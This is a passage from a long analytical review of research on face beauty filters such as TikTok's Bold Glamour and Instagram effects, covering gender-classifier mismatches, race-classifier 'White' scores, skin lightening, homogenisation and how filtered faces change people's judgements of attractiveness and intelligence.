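A follow-up, *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), argues that Western-centred norms influence both the faces that image generators produce and the faces that classifiers get right. But accuracy depends heavily on the classifier. In the same researchers' tests on faces from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, with no trait specified, InsightFace recognised 98% of Asian women, 92.5% of white women and only 58.5% of Black women. FairFace, a classifier trained on a set of faces balanced by race, gender and age, scored at least 99.5% in all three groups. If the mismatches in Bold Glamour come from a classifier, TikTok could probably remove most of them by changing it.

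### Hair length

Many of the women with mismatched outputs had their hair tied back, and the one man had longer hair. To test whether hair was the cause, Doh and colleagues used the photo-editing app FaceApp to lengthen the women's hair and shorten the man's in the portraits, then ran the filter again.

They report that this changed the type of output in 64.29% of cases, which is nine out of 14. But they list seven unchanged faces (five Black women, one white woman and one Latina), which would make the figure 50%. The percentage may count only the five Black women as unchanged, or it may be an arithmetic error.

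On either count, the new hair made no difference for five of the eight Black women. It changed the output for the other three, and for at least four of the remaining six people. So hair length seems to matter, but it can't fully explain why Black women fare worst. The filter may also respond to skin tone, hair texture or facial features, or to a loss of detail on the screen.

The researchers also edited faces that had received the expected version. The filter then applied the feminine style to men whose hair had been lengthened and the masculine style to women whose hair had been shortened. This is better evidence than the tied-back hair alone, because the same face appears with both hairstyles. However, an editing app may alter the skin or the outline of the face when it draws new hair, and the filter could be responding to that. Photographing the same women with their hair up and then down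 would avoid this problem.

Other systems have made the same mistake. SciTechDaily reported on a test of commercial face-analysis services in which one of the researchers, a long-haired man named Scheuerman, submitted his own picture. Half of the services labelled him female. The services also misidentified trans men as women up to 38% of the time, and they mislabelled every nonbinary person because their only labels were male and female.

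If Bold Glamour has only two styles, a more accurate classifier would not help nonbinary users. Doh and colleagues suggest turning off automatic gender classification and letting people choose the look they want. This would also solve mismatches, since a woman with short hair could pick the version she preferred. But if the filter is a single network with no separate classifier to turn off, TikTok would have to train a new network that takes the user's choice as an input.

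Choice would also preserve a use of these filters that some people value. In *Seamful Sutures*, Marghitu and O'Meara discuss Bold Glamour among the filters that let nonbinary and transgender users experiment with gender, and they object to accounts that mention only the harm to women. Someone who wants to see a more feminine or masculine version of their own face may be attracted to the opposite style, but at present they might have to change their hair to get it.

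### Whose features does the filter move towards?

To find out whether Bold Glamour pushes everyone towards the features of one race, Doh and colleagues compared the shape scores of the average faces. They treated each face as a point in a space with one dimension for every scale, so that similar faces lie close together. For two groups i and j of the same gender, they calculated:

Δd(i, j) = ‖F(i)* − F(j)‖ − ‖F(i) − F(j)‖

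F(i) is the average face of group i before the filter, and F(i)* is the same face afterwards. The double bars stand for straight-line distance. A negative result means the filter has moved group i's average face closer to the unfiltered average face of group j.

In an invented example with two scales, group i starts at (0, 0) and group j at (1, 0), so they are 1 apart. The filter moves group i to (0.6, 0.3). The remaining distance is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, so Δd is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

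Among women, the audit found that white, Latina and Asian faces all shifted most towards the average Black woman, whereas a white template would be expected to move the other groups towards the white average. Among men, white and Asian faces moved closest to the Latino average, while Black and Latino faces moved towards each other. The researchers also report that the filter changed the features of Black women and of Black and Latino men least. The scores describe only shape, so skin colour played no part in these results.

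Bold Glamour enlarges everyone's lips, so it moves people towards whichever group had the fullest lips to begin with. That movement doesn't show that TikTok modelled the filter on Black women. Suppose white women score −0.2 for lips, Asian women −0.1 and Black women 0.6, and a filter with no racial template adds 0.8 to everyone. White women's filtered score is then 0.6, which matches Black women's unfiltered score and is much further from Asian women's unfiltered score than before.

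The measure also allows larger decreases for groups that start farther apart. Two groups that are 0.2 apart can get at most 0.2 closer, while two groups that are 1.5 apart can get up to 1.5 closer. Dividing each change by the original distance would account for this.

The result also doesn't show homogenisation, the tendency of a filter to make different faces more alike. Testing for that requires comparing filtered faces with each other. In the lips example, Black women also gain 0.8 and finish at 1.4, so they are still 0.8 ahead of white women, the same gap as before the filter. Doh and colleagues compared filtered faces only with unfiltered ones, although the same 16 average faces would be enough to test for homogenisation.

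The change in Black women's features may also appear small because eight of the 26 women in the group received the masculine version, which enlarges the lips less. This would affect the result if the average filtered face includes everyone in the group. Using the audit's averages for women and men as rough values for the two versions, a group in which everyone got the feminine version would gain about 0.82, and one with eight mismatches about 0.76. The difference is modest, but it would make Black women appear less changed than if they had all received the feminine version.

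### The case for a Eurocentric standard

Doh and colleagues acknowledge that their shape results don't look like a simple shift towards white faces. They argue that the filter selectively combines fuller lips, a trait associated with Black women, with an ideal of lighter skin. They compare this with cosmetic surgery, where patients may want certain features of non-white groups even though Eurocentric standards, especially of skin tone, remain dominant.

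The argument is reasonable in itself. A beauty ideal can include features of people who otherwise rank low by its standards, and a white woman who adds fuller lips to her face doesn't become subject to racism. Marghitu and O'Meara cite the journalist Jia Tolentino's description of "Instagram Face", which combines full lips and catlike eyes with a small, neat nose. Tolentino also linked this look to a taste for the ethnically "exotic", and Bold Glamour might belong to the same fashion.

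But if the shape results point towards Black and Latino faces, the case for a Eurocentric standard depends heavily on skin, and the brightness results are too weak to support it. Men of every race became darker. Among women, only Black women became significantly lighter, and that result is no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. The brightness score also can't separate skin tone from make-up.

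*Filters of Identity* gives a longer list, saying that the filter moves faces towards "Western beauty standards" that include lighter skin, fuller lips, smaller noses and larger eyes. The audit reports slightly larger eyes in women, but its only scale for the nose runs from flat to pointed, so it doesn't directly measure width or size. The evidence for narrower noses comes from Toms and colleagues' small sample of women.

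The word "Western" is also broader than "Eurocentric". Full lips are fashionable in many Western countries today, so Bold Glamour probably does follow a Western standard in that sense, but that doesn't necessarily mean it models beauty on white Europeans. The Weizenbaum Institute article lists lighter skin, narrow noses and larger eyes as the Eurocentric features that the filter favours, but leaves out fuller lips, one of the changes best supported by the audit.

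The idea of selective borrowing could also explain any result. If a shift towards white features would confirm a Eurocentric standard, and a shift towards Black features would confirm that the standard borrows from Black people, no measurement could count against the idea. Researchers could avoid this by deciding beforehand which changes would support the claim. They might predict, for example, that noses become narrower and plain skin lighter in every group, and that both change most in the people who start furthest from the white average. An earlier study of Instagram filters, from which Doh and colleagues adapted some of their methods, tried to test for a white standard more directly.

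## Eight Instagram filters on a diverse set of faces: the test for a white standard of beauty

Between 2022 and 2024, Piera Riccio, Nuria Oliver and several co-authors tested eight popular Instagram filters on photographs of people from seven racial groups. Oliver later worked on the Bold Glamour audit, which adapted its brightness measure from this research. The audit looked for a white standard by comparing the shapes of average faces, while the Instagram researchers ran the photographs through software that predicts a person's race, to see whether it labeled them "White" more often after filtering.

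### Filtering 108,000 photographs

The photographs came from FairFace, a collection of 108,501 faces chosen for their diversity. Riccio and colleagues filtered them with OpenFilter, their system for running Instagram on a simulated phone, where a script moves the mouse in place of a user's finger. Instagram often exports filtered pictures as videos, which is slow, so the script takes a screenshot instead. It also pads the edges of each picture so that the app's buttons don't cover the face. Filtering the whole collection takes about five days.

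The researchers called the filtered copy FairBeauty. They had no ranking of Instagram filters, so they chose theirs from magazine and web articles and from the work of well-known filter makers. The makers had between 13,500 and 10.2 million followers, and one of them designed three of the eight filters. All eight, with names such as "Cute baby face" and "Shiny Foxy", reflect feminine ideals, so the results for men come from filters probably designed with women in mind.

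Each photograph in FairBeauty has only one filter, and each filter appears on about an eighth of the collection. This resembles the mixture in a social media feed, but FairBeauty can't be used to compare two filters on the same face. To make that comparison, the researchers applied all eight filters to every picture in a second collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild, which has more than 13,000 photographs of public figures.

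The main weakness of the test is that it compares the original image file with a screenshot of the filtered version in Instagram. Anything the app does to every image, such as compressing it, therefore counts as an effect of the filter. Riccio and colleagues don't report running unfiltered photographs through the app for comparison.

Mirabet-Herranz, Galdi and Dugelay did make this comparison in *Impact of Digital Face Beautification in Biometrics*, using other Instagram filters and a gender classifier from the software package DeepFace. The classifier recognised 84.4% of the women in the original photographs, but only 75.6% after the pictures had been uploaded to Instagram and downloaded again without a filter. With a filter called "Thinner face", it recognised 76.0%. The filter therefore made almost no difference compared with the unfiltered uploads, although a comparison with the originals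 alone would suggest that it lowered recognition by more than eight percentage points.

Nobody can now add the missing baseline under the original conditions, because outside creators made all eight filters and Meta (2024) has since withdrawn such effects. Running unfiltered photos through today's app would roughly show how Instagram itself changes a picture.

### Do the faces become more alike?

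The Instagram researchers measured homogenisation with face-recognition networks. Such a network turns a photograph x into a list of numbers, f(x), and places two pictures of the same person close together. For two different people, x and y, the researchers compared the distance between their filtered faces with the distance between their original ones:

Δ = ‖f(x*) − f(y*)‖ − ‖f(x) − f(y)‖

The asterisk marks a filtered picture, and a negative result means the filters have made the two people more alike.

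Riccio and colleagues used six networks, with a fresh sample of 500 pairs for each. The filtered faces were closer together on average in all six samples, with p-values below one in a quadrillion. Dividing each published test statistic by the square root of 500 gives the size of the effect, an average change of 0.4 to 1.4 times the standard deviation of the changes. If the changes follow a bell curve, the filters brought roughly 65% to 91% of pairs closer together, depending on the network. About seven in eight pairs would have had two different filters, which probably hid some of the effect.

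However, blurring also brought faces closer together. The researchers blurred the original photographs at two strengths and, separately, reduced them to 64 by 64 pixels. The filters had an effect comparable to one of these treatments, though which one depended on the network. Blurring removes details that distinguish people, as beauty filters do when they smooth the skin, but it doesn't give two people the same nose. Two women who lose their freckles and fine lines do look more alike, so this still counts as homogenisation, but it isn't evidence that the filters gave them similar features.

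Face recognition networks could also still tell the filtered faces apart easily. On the photographs of public figures, three networks were about 99.8% accurate without filters and at least 98% accurate with seven of the eight filters. Accuracy fell to about 96% with the eighth, "big city life", which also alters the colour and contrast of the whole picture.

### The "white" score

A filter could make faces more alike without making them look white, so *Racial Bias in the Beautyverse* used two race classifiers to test for a white standard. One is part of DeepFace, and the other is FairFace, which other researchers trained on the photo dataset of the same name. Each classifier gives a face a score for "White", and the study reports the average score for 5,000 people from each racial group.

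The average rose in all seven groups on both classifiers. On DeepFace, it went from 27.7 to 35.4 for Middle Eastern faces, from 20.7 to 26.9 for Latino faces, from 4.4 to 7.2 for Black faces and from 53.5 to 57.9 for white faces. The increases on FairFace were mostly smaller, ranging from 0.6 points for Southeast Asian faces to 5.1 for white faces.

The FairFace scores look unreliable, though. Even before filtering, Indian faces had an average "White" score of 42, and the classifier correctly identified only 15.7% of Southeast Asian faces. Two years later, the group repeated the test on 3,164 front-facing photographs of similar resolution, about 450 from each racial group. The same classifier then correctly identified 72% of Southeast Asian faces and labelled fewer than 1% of Indian faces as white. The quality or preparation of the pictures probably affected the earlier scores more than the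 people in them did.

The follow-up also added blurred photographs as a control. The table shows the percentage of each group that the classifiers labelled white, using the stronger of two blurs. DeepFace has a single category for Asian faces.

| Group | FairFace: original | FairFace: blurred | FairFace: filtered | DeepFace: original | DeepFace: blurred | DeepFace: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
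| Latino | 8.2 | 14.4 | 34.1 | 19.2 | 25.6 | 35.0 |
| Middle Eastern | 16.0 | 24.1 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 36.0 | 45.0 |
| Indian | 0.9 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 10.9 |
| Black | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| East Asian | 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | – | – | – |
| Southeast Asian | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | – | – | – |
| All Asian | – | – | – | 7.9 | 14.4 | 10.0 |
| White | 78.5 | 80.6 | 84.4 | 65.9 | 61.4 | 72.7 |

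The filters strongly shifted the classification of Latino and Middle Eastern faces towards "White". Blurring alone produced between a quarter and just over two-fifths of that shift, so loss of detail would leave a substantial part unexplained even if the filters removed as much detail as the blur. For Black faces, the filters and the blur had about the same effect, and DeepFace classified Asian faces as "White" more often when they were blurred than when they were filtered. The test therefore provides good evidence that the filters shift Latino and Middle Eastern faces towards "White", weaker evidence for Indian faces and very little for Black and East Asian faces.

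Both classifiers recognised white faces as white more often after filtering, whereas the stronger blur helped one classifier slightly and hurt the other. If the filters only removed information, the classifiers should have made more mistakes about white people too. The filters therefore seem to add something that both classifiers associate with white faces.

A filter can greatly increase the number of white labels without changing faces much. Suppose a classifier gives a man's photograph a score of 48 for Latino and 45 for White. If a filter lowers the first score by two points and raises the second by two, his label changes to White. This is most likely to happen where categories overlap, as these do, since many Latino people are also white. The categories also vary between studies. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image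 Generators*, stress that race has no scientific definition. They use four groups from the US census and "Other", so a Middle Eastern face has no category of its own.

### Which parts of the face matter?

In the follow-up, the researchers also tried to find out what had changed the classifiers' answers. They used a method from explainable AI, the study of why a model gives a particular output. The method covers different parts of a photograph and records how much the classifier's score changes each time. The researchers then kept the 5% of pixels that most affected the score, separately for the original and filtered faces.

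The researchers compared people whose label had switched to "White" with people whom the classifier had labelled correctly both times. On the FairFace classifier, 42% of the important pixels stayed the same in the first group and 47.7% in the second. The important pixels also brightened more in the first group, by 55 compared with 43.6. Both differences were statistically significant. DeepFace showed differences in the same directions, but they were small and could have been due to chance.

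The brightness result is hard to interpret because the important pixels moved. If half of them shift from eyebrows with a brightness of 60 to cheeks with a brightness of 160, their average rises by 50 even though no part of the face has become lighter. The Bold Glamour audit avoided this problem by comparing matching pixels in the two pictures.

The researchers concluded that the filters' changes to facial features matter in addition to lighter skin. They noted that among Latino and Middle Eastern faces, which changed label most often, the two sets of people differed less in brightness and in the position of the important pixels. They also showed two faces for which the classifier relied on the same area before and after filtering, the eyes in one and the nose in the other, although that area had not become brighter. The conclusion is plausible because the filters do change eyes and noses.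 But the method identifies only which areas of a picture influence the score, not what the filter did there, so the effect of a filtered nose could come from smoother skin rather than a narrower shape.

### What a race classifier measures

A race classifier learns from photographs that people have labelled. FairFace's labels record the race annotators saw in a picture, not how the people in it described themselves. The classifier can pick up anything that tends to go with a label, including make-up, lighting and picture quality. If the white women in its training photographs more often wore polished make-up, for example, a filter that adds such make-up could raise the "White" score of a woman of any race.

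Gender classifiers show that a filter can change a classifier's output without changing the trait being classified. Mirabet-Herranz and colleagues found that DeepFace correctly classified 75.6% of women in unfiltered uploads and 88.1% with an Instagram filter called "Glam Grain". They suggest that the filter's make-up-like effects lead the software to rate faces as more feminine. Their later study added filters from Snapchat and TikTok. In it, a second classifier called cvlib correctly classified 82% of men in unfiltered Snapchat uploads and 76% with the filter "Mellow glow". The filter did not change the men's sex, so a higher "woman" score is poor evidence that a filter changes someone's sex characteristics, and a higher "White" score is similarly poor evidence that it changes their racial features.

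The gender result also depends on the platform. Mirabet-Herranz and colleagues report that in one of the two photo collections, uploading pictures to TikTok without a filter raised DeepFace's accuracy on women from 85% to 90%, and neither of two TikTok beauty filters raised it further. In the other collection, accuracy was 88% for unfiltered uploads, 91% with one of these filters and 93% with the other.

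Filters change other estimates too. The TikTok filter "Spring glow" changed the software's estimate of women's ages by an average of 5.8 years in one collection, compared with 0.9 years for an unfiltered upload. Mirabet-Herranz writes in *Social media filters* that filters affect estimates of ethnicity, age and weight more than compression does.

One way to check a classifier is to ask people. In *What is Beautiful is Still Good* (2024), human raters misjudged ethnicity about four percentage points less often after filtering, while the Instagram researchers' classifiers made more mistakes about most groups. The studies used different photographs, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but people may not see the change that the classifiers detect.

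Other researchers have used filtered faces to test AI systems rather than the filters. In *Beauty and the Bias* (2025), AI models that accept both pictures and text judged original and beautified faces in 91 scenarios. Beautification strengthened gender bias in most of the models and weakened racial bias in some. Racial bias might have weakened because the filters made race less visible to the models, or because attractiveness had more influence on their answers.

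The "White" score combines skin, features, make-up and image quality, so it can detect a change in the overall look but not which of these caused it. A shape measurement can show that the lips grew or the nose narrowed, and whether the new shape is closer to one group's average, but it leaves out skin colour. The two measures can also give opposite results. Bold Glamour moved the face shapes of most groups of women closest to that of the average Black woman, but a filter that did this while lightening and smoothing the skin could still raise their "White" scores.

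Researchers could separate these influences by editing the same photographs in stages, changing only the shape, then only the skin colour, then only the make-up, and running the classifier after each step. If narrowing the nose and enlarging the eyes raised the "White" score with the skin unchanged, the case for a white standard in facial features would be much stronger. As a second control, they could compare photographs of people with and without ordinary make-up to measure how much make-up alone affects the score.

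### Skin tone and colourism

The charge of colourism is that filters favour lighter skin, whatever race a person appears to be. Amira Adawe, who runs a Minnesota nonprofit that campaigns against skin lightening, told MIT Technology Review that she often has to explain to girls in her workshops that a filter is lightening their skin. "This is just a filter," they tell her. Adawe wants a ban on filters that lighten faces. Snap, which owns Snapchat, said that its rules prohibit discrimination and that it tests its effects on a wide range of skin tones.

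A race classifier could easily miss what Adawe describes. In the follow-up, FairFace correctly identified 91.5% of Black faces before filtering and 90.7% afterwards. A filter could noticeably lighten all of these women's skin while the classifier still labelled them Black. This small change therefore counts against the idea that the filters make Black people look white to a classifier, but it is weak evidence about colourism.

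Measuring skin tone directly would be better. Mucher and colleagues did this for three AI image generators, using a colour system called CIELAB that records lightness separately from hue, alongside an automated race label. The two measures gave different results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, which produced the widest range of skin tones of the three even though its racial mix was furthest from the census figures.

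In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI tools that edit portraits from written instructions lighten people's skin. They started with 84 FairFace portraits, one for every combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age ranges. Three tools edited each portrait according to 20 instructions, such as showing the person as a doctor or a wheelchair user. None of the instructions mentioned skin tone or race. As scored by two AI models, 62% to 71% of the edited pictures showed lighter skin, depending on the tool. The figure was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black portraits, 54% for East Asian portraits and 44% for white ones.

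Thirty people also scored a sample of the pictures. They saw a similar difference between racial groups but much less lightening overall than the AI models did. On a scale where 3 means no change, the AI models gave the three editors average scores of 3.46 to 3.64 on this sample, while people gave them 3.18 to 3.22, about a third as far above 3. These editors are not beauty filters, but a generative filter could unintentionally lighten skin in the same way.

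The researchers added a description of the person's skin, features and hair to each instruction for the most affected editor. This lowered the average score on a five-point scale of racial change by 1.48 points for Black portraits and hardly changed it for white ones. The makers of a generative filter could add a similar constraint, although describing a face in words may be too slow for live video.

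### American and Chinese filters

If beauty filters impose a single standard, filters from different countries should change faces in similar ways. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework*, Ozturk, Conwill and colleagues (2025) compared 52 filters from Meitu and 21 from Pitu, both Chinese apps, with 32 from Instagram and 20 from Snapchat. They chose filters that altered different shares of the picture rather than choosing by popularity, which changes quickly. They applied each filter to 3,000 photographs of 1,000 people, using OpenFilter for three of the apps.

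They measured how much each filter interfered with face recognition. A recognition network gives high similarity scores to two pictures of the same person and low scores to pictures of different people. The measure d′ is the gap between the two averages, divided by the typical spread of the scores:

d′ = (mean for same person − mean for different people) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores. A higher d′ means the network can tell people apart more easily. Without filters, d′ was 12.66. It averaged 4.59 with the five most disruptive Instagram filters and 12.06 with the five least disruptive. For Meitu, the averages were 8.69 and 10.71. So Instagram had both the most and the least disruptive filters by this measure, while Meitu's filters varied less.

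Filters that changed the shape of the face interfered most. They were common on the American apps, while most of the Meitu filters and all the Pitu filters only added make-up or adjusted colours. But about a third of the Instagram filters in the sample were humorous, and these may stretch a face without being meant to make it attractive. The apps therefore differ partly because the sample mixed humorous filters with beauty filters. The study also didn't measure skin tone or whether faces moved towards any racial group's average, so it can't show whether American and Chinese beauty filters share a standard.

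Niu, the psychologist who studied edited photographs of American and Chinese women, told MIT Technology Review that the beautifying mode on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, smooths and lightens the face more than TikTok's does. She also said that white Americans tend to prefer filters that tan their skin, while Chinese women prefer filters that lighten it. This suggests at least two standards for skin tone, although it is one researcher's account and not a measurement of the two apps.

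Filters that follow different beauty standards could still make people look more alike. Suppose the average skin lightness is 70 for a group of white American women and 62 for a group of Chinese women. If one filter darkens the first group by three points and another lightens the second by three, the gap shrinks from eight points to two, even though neither filter is modeled on the other group.

Lighter skin also isn't necessarily an imitation of Europeans. The same article traces colourism to European ideals but adds that people in China link light skin with beauty and nobility, and that India's caste system traditionally ranked people with darker skin lower. Researchers can measure how much a Chinese filter lightens skin, but not which of these histories influenced its maker. Comparing the shape of the eyes and nose would be more informative, especially if researchers applied only each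 app's beauty filters to the same set of faces.

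## How people judge filtered faces: attractiveness, intelligence and gender

The halo effect is the tendency to credit attractive people with unrelated virtues such as intelligence or honesty. Psychologists have mostly studied it by comparing attractive people with less attractive ones, who may also differ in many other ways. A beauty filter lets them compare a person with a more attractive version of the same person. Aditya Gulati, Nuria Oliver and four colleagues did this in *What is Beautiful is Still Good*, with 462 faces and 2,748 raters.

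### One version of each face

The study used 300 faces from the Chicago Face Database, which the Bold Glamour audit also drew on. These were split equally between women and men and among six ethnic groups. The database has few older people, so the researchers added 162 faces from FACES, a collection that covers ages 19 to 80 but includes only white people.

The filter came from an unnamed selfie-editing app with more than 500 million downloads. It alters skin tone, eyes, nose, chin, cheekbones and lips. The researchers' agreement with the app's provider prevents them from publishing the filtered pictures, so outsiders can't measure how strong the changes were or compare them with those of Bold Glamour.

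Each rater saw ten different people, five of them with the filter, and nobody saw both versions of the same face. This was to avoid bias, according to South China Morning Post's *Beauty filters make you look more intelligent and trustworthy, scientists say*. Someone who saw both pictures might notice the retouching and judge that instead of the person. The raters didn't know that any of the pictures had a filter. They estimated each person's age, gender and ethnicity, and scored attractiveness, intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability, happiness, femininity and unusualness from 1 to 7. Each picture received about 30 ratings, and the researchers compared the median scores of the two versions.

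### More attractive and younger

The filter raised the attractiveness score of 96% of the faces and lowered none. The average went from 3.57 to 5.01, and the share of faces scoring at least 5 went from about 17% to 75%.

Faces with low scores gained the most. Some of this is probably chance, because a face that happened to get harsh raters the first time would tend to score higher with a new group even without a filter. But the standard deviation of the scores also fell, from 0.91 to 0.77, which this kind of chance would not explain.

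People also looked 5.9 years younger on average with the filter: 2.3 years for young adults, 11 for the middle-aged and 7.7 for the oldest group. Middle-aged people gained more attractiveness than young adults did (1.57 points against 1.18), which narrowed the gap between them. The middle-aged scored significantly higher in attractiveness than the oldest group after filtering but not before.

Raters also thought the filtered women would stand out more in a crowd, by 0.53 points, while the men's score rose by only 0.09. Each rater saw only five filtered faces, mixed with five ordinary ones. An unusually attractive face would stand out among them, but might not in a feed full of filtered faces, so this result need not conflict with the evidence that filters make faces more alike.

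### What happened to the halo

With the filter on, the same people also seemed more intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy. To measure the halo effect, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores for each trait. For intelligence in the original pictures, the line was:

intelligence = 3.18 + 0.30 × attractiveness

The slope of 0.30 means a face one point more attractive than another tended to score 0.30 points higher for intelligence. The average scores below come from these lines, and the last column gives the share of the variation between faces that attractiveness accounts for.

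| Trait | Average score | Slope | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 4.25 → 4.71 | 0.30 → 0.12 | 33% → 4% |
| Trustworthiness | 4.05 → 4.35 | 0.20 → 0.17 | 18% → 7% |
| Sociability | 3.95 → 4.68 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 36% → 32% |
| Happiness | 3.47 → 4.22 | 0.39 → 0.35 | 26% → 19% |

The researchers conclude that the filter weakened the halo effect for intelligence and trustworthiness. The evidence for intelligence is strong, but the slope relating attractiveness to perceived trustworthiness hardly changed. The filter also made the faces differ less in attractiveness, which reduces how much of the variation in perceived trustworthiness attractiveness can explain. With the same slope and the same scatter around the line, this narrower spread alone would have reduced the share explained from 18% to about 14%.

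They attribute this to saturation, meaning that beyond a certain point, extra attractiveness adds little to how intelligent or trustworthy someone seems. Among the 79 people who already scored at least 5 for attractiveness, the filter significantly raised ratings of sociability and happiness but not intelligence or trustworthiness. It raised ratings of all four traits among the other 383. A slight increase in intelligence or trustworthiness ratings could have gone undetected in a group of 79, although the group was large enough to detect the increases in sociability and happiness.

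### Women and men

The filter increased women's lead in attractiveness, raising their scores by 1.53 points and men's by 1.34. Gulati and Oliver (2024) report in *When beauty filters reality* that raters considered men more intelligent than women and that the filter widened this gap. However, the appendix to the full study reports no significant gap in median intelligence scores before or after filtering, although men's scores rose slightly more.

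The gap comes from a second analysis, which uses every individual rating and adjusts for how attractive the rater found the face. Together, the two analyses suggest that women were rated less intelligent than men who seemed equally attractive, but not less intelligent overall. This is still a gender bias, but a narrower one than the summary implies.

In this second analysis, the intelligence gap grew by 331% among male raters and 159% among female raters. When the starting gap is small, even a small increase can produce a large percentage. For example, a rise from 0.03 to 0.13 points would be a 333% increase. The researchers also converted the original and filtered ratings to separate scales, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

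They also claim that men judged women less intelligent with the filter than without it. But their chart shows each score relative to the scores women gave women, so it can't show whether men's ratings fell or just rose less than women's.

Gulati and Oliver also write that filters influence male raters more than female raters. This was true for attractiveness, intelligence and trustworthiness. The attractiveness gap between female and male faces grew by 85% among male raters and 18% among female raters. For sociability and happiness, the gap grew more among female raters. Both male and female raters considered women more trustworthy than men before filtering, but only female raters did afterwards.

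### Do filters hide ethnicity?

Raters misjudged ethnicity slightly less often after the faces were filtered, by 4.2 percentage points on average. This is evidence against the claim that filters erase ethnic features, at least for this filter and a group of raters who were 83% white.

Raters' improved accuracy in identifying race doesn't rule out the filter making faces look whiter, an effect that some software tests of Instagram filters detected. Such a filter could help raters correctly identify the 212 white people among the 462 faces while causing more mistakes about everyone else. For this to explain the whole improvement, the error rate on white faces would have had to fall by at least nine percentage points. That seems unlikely if raters already recognised most of them as white, but the study doesn't give separate figures for each group.

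The study also found no significant differences in attractiveness between ethnic groups, with or without the filter. However, it asked raters to compare each person with others of the same race and gender, so the scores can't show whether raters preferred the looks of one group to another. The same instruction should have reduced the differences between women and men, which makes the remaining differences more striking.

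### Trust in filtered photos and videos

A filter doesn't always make someone seem more trustworthy. Gulati and his colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which women found men with filtered Tinder photos more attractive but less trustworthy. People choosing a date may be more alert to deception than paid raters going on gut feeling.

Herring, Yang and Dainas (2024), in *The Filtered Appeal*, tested video, which is closer to what people see on TikTok. They showed 860 people a clip of an actor, either a woman or a man, posing as an art student who needed money for a laptop. They used the Meitu app to make versions of each actor that differed in attractiveness. Viewers didn't rate the filtered versions as less authentic. Those who found the man more attractive were somewhat more willing to give him money, though the link was only marginally significant (p = 0.059). There was no such link for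 the woman.

Viewers also tended to trust a strongly beautified actor more if they were the same sex as the actor. But the experiment used only one actor of each sex, so it can't separate the effect of gender from the effect of the individual actors. The woman's least attractive version was an edit designed to make her look untrustworthy, not her real face, so comparing it with the beautified versions probably exaggerates the effect of a beauty filter.

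### The argument that filters level the field

Gulati, Lepri and Oliver (2024), in *Lookism*, set out a case for filters as a remedy for lookism, the treatment of people as better or worse because of their appearance. Filters offer a "democratization of beauty" because anyone with a phone can appear to meet society's standards. If the gap narrows between people who naturally meet those standards and people who don't, discrimination might decrease too. The rating study offers some support, because less attractive people gained more from the filter and the halo effect for intelligence weakened.

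However, the benefit depends on who uses the filter. Suppose two job applicants have attractiveness scores of 3 and 5 in their original photos, and 4.6 and 5.9 with a filter. The study's fitted lines predict these intelligence scores:

| Who uses the filter | Less attractive applicant | More attractive applicant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.08 | 4.68 | 0.60 |
| Both | 4.66 | 4.82 | 0.16 |
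| Only the less attractive | 4.66 | 4.68 | 0.02 |
| Only the more attractive | 4.08 | 4.82 | 0.74 |

The filter narrows the gap if both applicants use it, but widens it if only the more attractive one does. Nearly 80% of the study's raters said they never used beauty filters when posting pictures, and younger raters used them more often. Since young people already scored highest for attractiveness, real filter use may narrow the gap less than the experiment suggests.

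Gulati and colleagues also say that filters strengthen gender stereotypes, which is the main objection to their own argument. In a statement from her institute, ELLIS Alicante (2024), Oliver said that filters can reduce certain biases but "also risk perpetuating harmful stereotypes and social inequalities". The objection is well supported for attractiveness, where women's lead over men clearly grew, and less so for intelligence. Filters also leave the beauty standard in place. They help more people meet it, but people who look attractive are still judged to be more sociable and happier, by almost as large a margin as without filters.

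### The same preference in image generators

AI image generators can produce attractive faces without starting from a real person. Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, asked 27 generators for images of people such as nurses and cooks, without mentioning looks. American raters saw faces from 23 of the generators and rated each set more attractive than photographs of real people, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a 7-point scale. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, used prompts that described positive, negative and neutral features, but 86.5% of the images showed people with lighter skin, and raters placed 74% in a younger age group.

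Image generators also show the halo effect. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* found that when two versions of Stable Diffusion drew "intelligent", "trustworthy", "sociable" or "happy" people, the faces were generally more similar to those they drew for "attractive" people than for "unattractive" people. In the newer version, women's faces were closer to the "attractive" faces even when the prompt didn't name a trait.

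One source of the preference may be the people who help to train the generators. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026), 47 people ranked images and tended to put the faces they found more attractive higher, even when told to judge image quality. Developers use rankings like these to train models that score a generator's output. When the researchers prompted a generator for "an unattractive face" and used one such model to steer it, the predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. A generator's preference could also carry over to filters, since YouTube uses an image generator to create training pictures for its filters.

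Seeing AI-generated faces may affect how people judge others. In an experiment by Alvero and colleagues, 570 people rated job applicants, some after seeing profiles with highly attractive AI-generated faces. Those who had seen the generated faces recommended 72.5% of a later set of real applicants for interview, compared with 77.4% among people who had seen ordinary photographs. Retouched photographs had no such effect, but the retouching only smoothed and brightened the skin. A filter that also reshapes the face might have a larger effect.

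## Experiments that put a filter on the viewer's own face

Strangers who rate a filtered photograph usually don't see the original, but the person wearing the filter knows both faces. A filter that impresses other people might therefore please the wearer or make their unfiltered face look worse to them. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to see themselves with or without a filter and comparing how the groups feel.

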